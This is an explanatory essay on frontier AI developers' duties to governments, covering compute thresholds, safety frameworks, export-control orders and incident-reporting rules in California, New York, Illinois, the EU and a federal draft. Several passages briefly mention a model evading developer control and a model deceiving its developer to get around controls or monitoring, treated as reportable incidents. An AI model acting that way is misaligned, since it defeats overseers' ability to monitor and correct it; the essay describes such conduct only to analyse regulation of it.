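# What frontier AI developers owe national governments

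## Frontier developers, governments and the kinds of duty between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the best known. Since 2023 governments have asked, and sometimes ordered, these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish plans for handling severe risks, report accidents and guard their systems against theft. In June 2026 the US government went further and told one company that it could not serve foreign customers without a licence.

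A country's national framework for AI is the set of laws, orders, agencies and agreements through which it governs the technology. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the American framework is a patchwork of measures from state legislatures, federal agencies and the White House. Some of a developer's duties under it may be promises the developer could abandon, while others carry fines.

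### Who counts as a frontier developer

Most legal definitions start from training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

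A 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that rate would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

The number of models a law covers depends heavily on where the legislature sets the threshold. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 and around fifteen were between the two thresholds. The three largest all date from 2025, so the list probably lags behind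 the models now on sale, but it gives an idea of how many more models the lower threshold covers. Anthropic (2026), in a proposal for federal law, also chose 10^25, combined with either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending.

Compute is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes a poor one if smaller models become as capable as larger ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence. European officials can respond by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk. California has a slower process, in which a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature.

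### What the rules guard against

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model and can run it without the developer's safeguards. This is why nearly all the laws and codes in the CSIS comparison require developers to protect weights from theft.

Anthropic's proposal covers the four risks that dominate the debate, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains briefly. The first is cyberattack, because frontier models can now find critical software flaws in large numbers, which helps defenders but also increases the danger to hospitals and power grids. The second is biological weapons, because abilities that speed up drug discovery could also make a dangerous virus cheaper to develop. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's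 control. The fourth is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems.

Rules differ in which of the four risks they cover. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition omits automated AI research, which fits badly with thresholds for casualties and damage because the research itself injures nobody. Anthropic includes it on the ground that it could accelerate or amplify the other three. The EU's code of practice for these models adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

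Developers address such risks in safety frameworks, which are published documents explaining how a company tests for severe risks and decides whether to develop or release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published one. Six of the twelve frameworks cover automated AI research in some form.

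In a typical framework, the company describes a level of ability that would be dangerous, tests its models for signs of it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches it. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The company generally sets the levels, runs the tests and judges the results, which is one reason governments have taken an interest in these documents.

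### What gives a duty its force

A duty can come from a promise the company makes, a contract, a statute, or an official's order to that company in particular.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government without any statute requiring it. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with help from independent experts. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules later. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

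A contract binds a company because the company signed it, and only as far as its terms go. The nearest example in frontier testing is the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI each made with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Nothing obliged developers to sign, and some frontier companies had no such agreement.

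A statute binds a developer whether or not it agrees. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify. The first two are tampering with or theft of model weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which does not require an injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

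An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it applies to a private company only through powers that the constitution or a statute already provides. Other officials can use such powers too. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night. The letter's legal force came from statutes, but officials chose which company to restrict and when, and the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

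In practice these categories overlap. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic's accompanying agreement to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and tell it of malicious activity. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. No statute specifically required either step, yet neither looks much like the promises of 2023. How freely a company made a commitment matters when judging its worth, and the word "voluntary" is a weak guide to how free the choice was.

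### How the United States got here

American policy began with promises from seven companies in July 2023. The White House announced that eight more had joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

The first compulsory duty came on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register, required companies developing the largest models to give the government their safety test results and describe how they protected the models' weights. Boak reported in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* that the administration was starting to put the requirement into effect in January 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

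Some states passed their own laws. California passed its law in September 2025, the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December and Illinois in 2026. The Trump administration opposed such laws and in December 2025 ordered the creation of a litigation unit to challenge them.

The administration's own position shifted in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the administration became more concerned about frontier safety from then on, according to CSIS. In May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing. An executive order of June 2 invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and the letter to Anthropic came ten days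 later. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits. On December 3 the White House and the signers agreed on the accord's first deadlines, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

### The public bodies involved

Five sets of officials appear again and again in developers' dealings with governments. Their powers differ a good deal.

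- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the unit of NIST that tests frontier models. It gets access through agreements that EY, the accounting firm, describes as voluntary, and it cannot block a release.
- The White House AI task force, whose official name is the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates federal policy and makes recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
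- State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of their states. They can investigate developers and sue them under state law.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can bring a model under the strictest of those duties even if the model falls below the compute threshold.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models. It depends on developers' cooperation and has no legal power to demand access.

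The task force is the hardest of these to classify. Several of its members hold real powers in their own agencies, including Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, but the task force's main job so far is to write a report within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter covers whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. The same is true of most federal AI policy since January 2025. A later president could reverse nearly all of it, as happened to the 2023 order.

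A frontier developer must decide which duties it should accept, including those that no law yet imposes and those that it thinks mistaken. It must also decide what it may ask of society in return. Anthropic's proposal, for example, sets out obligations for developers and separately lists public investments that no company could supply alone, intended to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Finally, the developer must decide how it should deal with the officials who write and enforce the rules, given that it often knows more about the technology than they do and has a great deal of money at stake in their decisions.

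## Whether a company should accept duties set by a government

Accepting a duty can mean obeying a valid law, doing more than the law requires, or supporting a law that does not exist yet. A company can do any of these without the others. A developer that reports an accident to California on time while lobbying Congress to displace the state's law is obeying a law it does not support. Meta did more than the law requires, without asking for a new law, when it held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed that Meta had not first called on everyone else to do the same, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

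Few people dispute that a company has a duty to obey valid law, though it may ask a court whether a particular order is valid. People disagree about how much more a company should do and which laws it should support.

### Arguments for accepting

Frontier models put people at risk without their consent. A hospital patient who has never used a model may suffer from a cyberattack that the model made possible, and has no practical way to bargain with its developer. If it is wrong to expose people to serious danger without giving them a say, and only a government can act for all of them, then the developer ought to accept limits that a government sets. One objection is that almost every useful activity puts strangers at some risk, and the same patient may benefit from a drug that AI helped to find. That is a good reason not to demand zero risk, but developers can still accept limits, as drivers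 accept speed limits. A harder problem is that the patient may live in a country whose government has no power over the developer.

The developer also knows things that outsiders cannot easily find out. It sees the test results first and watches how a model behaves inside the company before anyone else can use it. Someone who alone knows of a danger to others should warn them, so the developer should accept duties to disclose what it knows. This argument supports reporting and outside testing, but it does not show that a government should decide which models a company may release. Opponents of regulation argue from the same premise that the company should make that decision because it knows the most.

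The third argument, made by Zuckerberg, is that the "significant liability" a company would face already gives it reason to be careful. This holds when the company can pay for the harm it does, but a frontier developer could be "judgment-proof", the legal term for a defendant who cannot pay.

A developer worth $40 billion might have a model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $400 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an expected 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million of damage a year, so society would gain. The owners, however, can lose no more than their $40 billion company. The safeguard saves them only 0.5% × $40 billion = $200 million a year, so a company that considers only its owners' money will not buy it. The company would have to be worth at least $80 billion for the safeguard to save its owners as much as it costs.

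For a company worth $1 trillion, the owners' saving is the full $500 million, so Zuckerberg's argument is much stronger for the largest developers than for a smaller one. But it assumes that courts would make the company pay. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the saving would drop to $250 million, and the largest company would go without the safeguard too. Some harms would also cost more than any company is worth. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, assuming $10 million a life.

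Liability can be expensive, but companies pay it only after the alleged harm, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay it. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, notes that Meta had just agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits over the design of Facebook and Instagram, without admitting wrongdoing.

Something besides liability therefore has to supply the missing incentive. A law could require the safeguard. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion would also work in principle, since the safeguard would cut a fairly priced premium from $1 billion to $500 million, saving more than the safeguard costs. But the insurer would need to have $100 billion and to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. A law that binds every developer would also prevent any of them from gaining $400 million a year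 on its rivals by skipping the safeguard.

Liability can still be useful. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would keep developers accountable for severe harms and rule out blanket exemptions. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, objects that OpenAI states the principle but leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

The last argument is that companies lack the authority to decide how quickly to build systems that could change everyone's safety and livelihood. That is a political decision, and in a democracy such decisions belong to people whom voters can remove, unlike a company's chief executive. OpenAI accepts this conclusion in its blueprint, writing that democratic governments must determine the rules and safeguards and that no single lab should settle the pace of innovation. The argument is stronger for a statute that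 legislators debated in public than for an appointed official's unexplained order, such as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. It also depends on the government being able to reach its own decisions. Khan argues that if officials merely ratify what companies propose, society has not chosen its own direction.

### Arguments against, and the replies

The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people in it, and that no central authority can collect it all. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this often makes regulation both ineffective and burdensome. Regulators of frontier AI face a version of this problem because the methods for testing a model and the people who understand it are mostly inside the companies.

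Governments know some things that developers do not. OpenAI points to classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. According to Khan, officials still lack workable arrangements for applying that knowledge to a model, such as clearances and ways of sharing data between agencies. Hayek's point is therefore a strong objection to rules that dictate how to train a model, but a much weaker one to a duty to let someone test it. In addition, his alternative to central planning was the price system, and prices carry little information about harm to people outside the sale.

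A related objection is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology. A society can easily redirect a new technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to redirect. A law written early may therefore make companies work hard on the wrong dangers.

With a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort (presumably a rough figure), while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Amodei reports that this has happened several times under Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. A company can then rewrite its policy, but a legislature is much slower to amend a statute. For these reasons, Amodei had mixed feelings about the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

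In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected severe risks from AI but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. It concluded that the law should begin with transparency. It reasoned that disclosure would not commit anyone to a particular remedy, and that legislators could later use the resulting evidence to write narrower rules. It supported the state laws in California, New York and Illinois on that basis. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for binding rules, mainly because the Mythos model had shown that frontier AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. He now compares AI to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

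This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, but the evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Mythos is evidence for binding rules on cyberattack. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that loss of control may not be far behind, yet the proposal would require tests for both. The main evidence also came from Anthropic's own model, and the essay mentions nothing learned from reports under the transparency laws, so the order of events does not show that disclosure served the purpose Anthropic intended. The best reply is that equally good evidence of biological risk might not arrive until a catastrophe has happened.

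Another way to avoid bad early rules is to let a regulator revise them. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from whichever party has the most technical skill. Khan wants the agency to consult the public and give reasons for each change.

Critics also argue that compliance costs protect companies that are already large. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 10% for one with revenue of $100 million. The usual reply is to exempt small companies. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed exempting models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits, and California's $500 million revenue test has a similar effect. At that revenue, the same audit would cost 2%, which is unlikely to decide whether a company survives. Khan is less satisfied, because the audit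 is still a financial barrier when a start-up reaches the frontier. Whether that matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audit.

The last objection is that a state may misuse its power over AI companies, for instance to punish one that has displeased it or to favour another. This worry is no longer confined to people who dislike regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were calling the administration's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

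Their complaint is an argument for better law. Without a statute on frontier AI, officials still have export controls and other general powers, and can use them with little warning. Amodei doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies. He would let the government block a model only for four named risks, with protections against political favouritism. OpenAI would give its evaluator no power to block a model. That leaves less power to abuse, but the public would have to rely on the developer's judgement after a bad result.

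### Three accounts of corporate duty

These arguments are about AI policy. Behind them is an older dispute about what a company is for.

The best-known position is the economist Milton Friedman's. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) argues that an executive is an employee of the owners and should generally make as much money for them as possible while keeping to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". In his view, executives who spend company money on a social goal, such as reducing pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, are in effect taxing the owners, customers or staff and deciding how to use the proceeds. Those are functions of government, and nobody elected the executives to perform them.

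On Friedman's account, the developer in the earlier example should not buy the $400 million safeguard unless the law requires it or ethical custom already forbids exposing the public to such a risk. But he allows owners to set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit. Investors who knowingly bought into a company that promised to put safety first would have little reason to complain that its safety spending taxed them.

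Friedman's essay gives little guidance to a company that is helping to write the rules, because it treats the rules as already in place, like those of a game. If the company may spend money to loosen them, it partly sets the main limit on its own pursuit of profit. Yet Friedman's objection to executives who act as unelected legislators also applies here, and suggests that a developer should give officials honest information and leave the decision to them. The essay does not settle whether a company may push for looser rules or should only inform the officials who write them.

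The philosopher Joseph Heath also defends profit, but for a reason that gives companies more duties. Heath argues that society lets companies compete for profit because competition makes markets efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. A company that profits from a market failure, such as a cost that falls on outsiders, undermines the benefits that justify seeking profit. A review of Heath's book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the resulting duties, which are to minimize harm to outsiders, reduce gaps in information, avoid erecting barriers to competitors, and not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections.

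On Heath's approach, a developer should buy the safeguard, because otherwise outsiders bear the cost of going without it. The reviewer asks why a company would give up profit for efficiency. A company that pays $400 million to save its owners $200 million may also fall behind a competitor that does not. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that in imperfect markets Heath's approach either demands too much or, if it gives up on efficiency, demands too little.

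Before the rules are written, Heath's list rules out two common kinds of lobbying: fighting a law because it would make the company pay for its own risks, and shaping a law so that it shuts out rivals. But the list doesn't require a company to support a good law, so a company could comply by staying silent. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that a theory built on market failure also needs amending to cover companies that harm society by seeking favours from the state, because that is a failure of government rather than of the market.

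Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, who write about management and business ethics, begin with places where the state is absent. In *The new political role of business in a globalized world* (2011), they reject the strict division in which governments provide public goods and companies only make profits, arguing that globalization has broken it down. Their approach is known as political corporate social responsibility. *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, 2016) defines it as covering companies that take part in public debate and collective decisions, or provide public goods, where authorities are "unable or unwilling" to do so. The description fits frontier AI in the United States quite well, since Congress has passed no general law on it.

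The theory attaches a condition to this larger role. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Scherer (2011) argues in *Towards a Political Conception of Corporate Social Responsibility* that a rule is legitimate only if it could rest on reasoned discussion among the people it may affect. Scherer's model is the Forest Stewardship Council, which companies and campaign groups founded in 1993 after governments had failed to agree on how to protect forests. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, a structure meant to balance their power, and independent bodies certify the timber. On Scherer and Palazzo's view, a developer should therefore help fill the gap in the law, but a standard that developers agreed among themselves would not meet the condition. One worry is that a company in such a forum still works for its owners and has more money and technical knowledge than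 the other participants. A more cautious version of the theory would let companies give evidence but leave the decisions to others.

Suppose a legislature asks a large developer to comment on a draft law requiring the $10 million audit. Friedman's essay gives the developer no clear reason to mention that the fee would be a far greater burden for a small rival. Under Heath's rules, the developer would accept the audit and avoid terms that keep the rival out. Scherer and Palazzo would have it make its case in public, where the rival and people exposed to the risk could respond. Heath's standard and Scherer and Palazzo's are more useful to a company that wants to be trusted to help write the rules than Friedman's, which was made for a company that accepts the existing rules.

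### What developers say they want

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three want independent testing and a body led by the United States, but differ over the US government's role. Google is therefore not one of the companies that want governments to leave them alone.

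OpenAI's position has become less clear since June. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman wrote on November 30 that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. But the accompanying essay relies on limits that the labs would agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This is compatible with the June blueprint if the agreement is a stopgap until Congress acts. Amodei, writing on the same day, called for the limits to be set in law. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) noted that this call was received coolly outside Anthropic, and the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind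 and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Meta puts more trust in each company's own judgement. Zuckerberg relies on competition as well as liability, arguing that a lab that neglects alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, will fall behind. Thomas also quotes his view that outside evaluation is good practice that other labs "can just do" too. Customers have reason to prefer a model that follows their instructions, but much less reason to pay for lowering the risk to strangers, which is where the case for government involvement began. However, Zuckerberg was answering a call for a coordinated slowdown and did not reject every possible law. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed that call within hours, which hardly suggests a settled preference for light rules, although endorsing it does not amount to supporting a particular statute.

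The clearest resistance to new restrictions has come from a wider group of companies and investors. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, is among the executives who think regulation would hurt American companies competing with China. In July 2026 Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and about twenty others, including venture capital firms, published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argue that such models help smaller companies compete and let many more researchers look for flaws, and that a ban would push innovation overseas. OpenAI later joined them.

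Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied wanting a ban on open models but called for the same compulsory tests for open and closed models, arguing that open models are hard to fit with guardrails and that their use is hard to monitor.

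## Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

Legislators who disagree about testing and open models have still agreed that developers should publish how they manage severe risks and tell the government when something goes badly wrong. All nine laws, bills and codes that CSIS compared call for developers to assess a model's risks, reduce them, and describe how they do so in a published safety framework. Many also include a duty to report incidents.

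Such a law can work even if officials don't know what a safe model looks like, because the company chooses its own danger levels and safeguards and the state holds it to them.

### From the training run to the incident report

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies as soon as a company starts training a model that it intends to take past the 10^26 threshold. A company can also cross the threshold by fine-tuning a model that began below it. A developer counts as "large" only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a young company could train a leading model and owe only the lighter duties until the January after its revenue passes that figure. Those duties are to publish basic facts about each model, report incidents, and make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

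New York and Illinois add a form of registration. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as it left the state senate, requires yearly renewal, a list of major owners and three named contacts.

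A large developer must publish a safety framework. SB 53 lists ten topics for it, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards at each threshold, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. It sets no minimum standard for any topic. For example, a developer must explain how it "approaches" outside evaluation, but a framework that says it uses very little might comply. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) is worded slightly more firmly, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic.

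The statute makes the framework binding by requiring the developer to "implement" and "comply with" what it has written. A company that promised to hold back any model above a certain danger level, and then released one, would be breaking the law as well as its own policy. It may change the policy, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken its framework, release the model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later.

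The EU Code of Practice, a detailed guide that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, requires more. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to have a "state-of-the-art" framework with defined risk tiers and to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

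Each new or substantially modified frontier model needs its own report. In the three states, every frontier developer publishes facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a major model. The state reports are due at release, so officials may first read them when the public does. In Europe, developers send a fuller Model Report to the AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI.

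Every three months, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York requires the state to agree to it. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

The last step is a report, which the developer files only if there is a critical safety incident. The report can be brief. On the state forms, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The developer can amend the report as it learns more. All three states enforce every step with fines, and the laws in California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers.

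### Five sets of rules compared

The table compares these state and European rules with the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| Rules | Who has duties | What developers publish | What counts as an incident | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
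| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; report with each model | Access to or theft of weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour notice goes to police or another suitable authority | In force |
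| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general; 24-hour notice as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework due from 2028 in the engrossed text |
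| EU Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk; full documents go to the AI Office | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office | AI Act duties in force; the Code is one way to meet them |
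| Great American AI Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Safety framework; report with each model | Any unauthorized access to weights; failure of risk-mitigation measures; loss of control | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | CAISI | Discussion draft, not law |

Only the Californian and European duties bind developers in December 2026. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU's duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 of the Act itself requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious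 incidents to the AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, so even providers that do not follow the Code have this duty. The Code adds the exact timetable for reporting.

The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The sponsors of the federal proposal had released it for comment but had not yet introduced it as a bill when the Institute for Law & AI (2026) analysed it.

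In negotiations over New York's law, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders won a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. This lower threshold may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a developer in California could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is complete, which might take months.

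### A worked example: copied weights

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states and in the EU, where it follows the Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, its security team learns that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. There are no known injuries.

The developer owes the three states no incident report, so the 24-hour, 72-hour and 15-day deadlines don't apply. California's definition covers copied weights only if death or bodily injury results. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the engrossed text in Illinois repeat this condition word for word.

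The EU Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and expressly includes the copying of weights, so the AI Office should have a report by Saturday, January 16. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal draft, would also count the copying as an incident by itself. If it were law, the developer would have to report to CAISI by January 26.

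Now suppose the developer also learns that morning that the thief is using the model to attack hospitals in Chicago and Berlin, that patients in both have died, and that the attack is continuing. Much more is due:

- By Tuesday at 9 a.m., after 24 hours, the developer must tell police or another suitable authority, because lives are in imminent danger. All three states require this.
- By Wednesday, after two days, it must report to the EU AI Office if the attack amounts to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
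- By Thursday at 9 a.m., after 72 hours, it must report to the New York office and to both the agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- By Tuesday, January 26, after 15 days, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Under the Code, the developer also updates the AI Office every four weeks until the incident is resolved and files a final report within 60 days of its resolution, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

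The first version of the story shows the larger fault in the state laws. A warning is most useful when the thief has the weights but has not yet used them, because officials could alert hospitals and look for the thief. The state laws require a report only after somebody is hurt, and even then the developer has to connect the injury to its own model, which may be running on a computer it cannot see. A developer in this position should tell the government on Monday even if no statute requires it, because nobody else may know of the danger and calling takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent.

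### Where the duty fails

The injury requirement is clear, but other parts of the state definition are vague. None of the three state texts defines "loss of control". A model's deception counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and two competent safety teams could easily disagree about whether it does. The company makes that judgement itself and has an obvious incentive to decide that no report is required.

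The federal draft has the opposite problem. It drops the injury requirement, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out, but it also counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, this could include every time a user tricks a model into answering a forbidden question. CAISI might then have to find a report of stolen weights among many trivial ones. The draft also leaves out deception by the model, perhaps the most useful early sign of loss of control. The draft would let the Commerce Department make rules, which could clear up some of this.

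Waiting for detailed regulations can delay a reporting duty for years. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of services such as power and water to report serious cyberattacks, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued regulations. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) was still a proposal, open for comment until June 2024, more than two years after the law passed. Detailed regulations tell companies what to report, but California chose to put its duty into effect without waiting for them, using imprecise wording.

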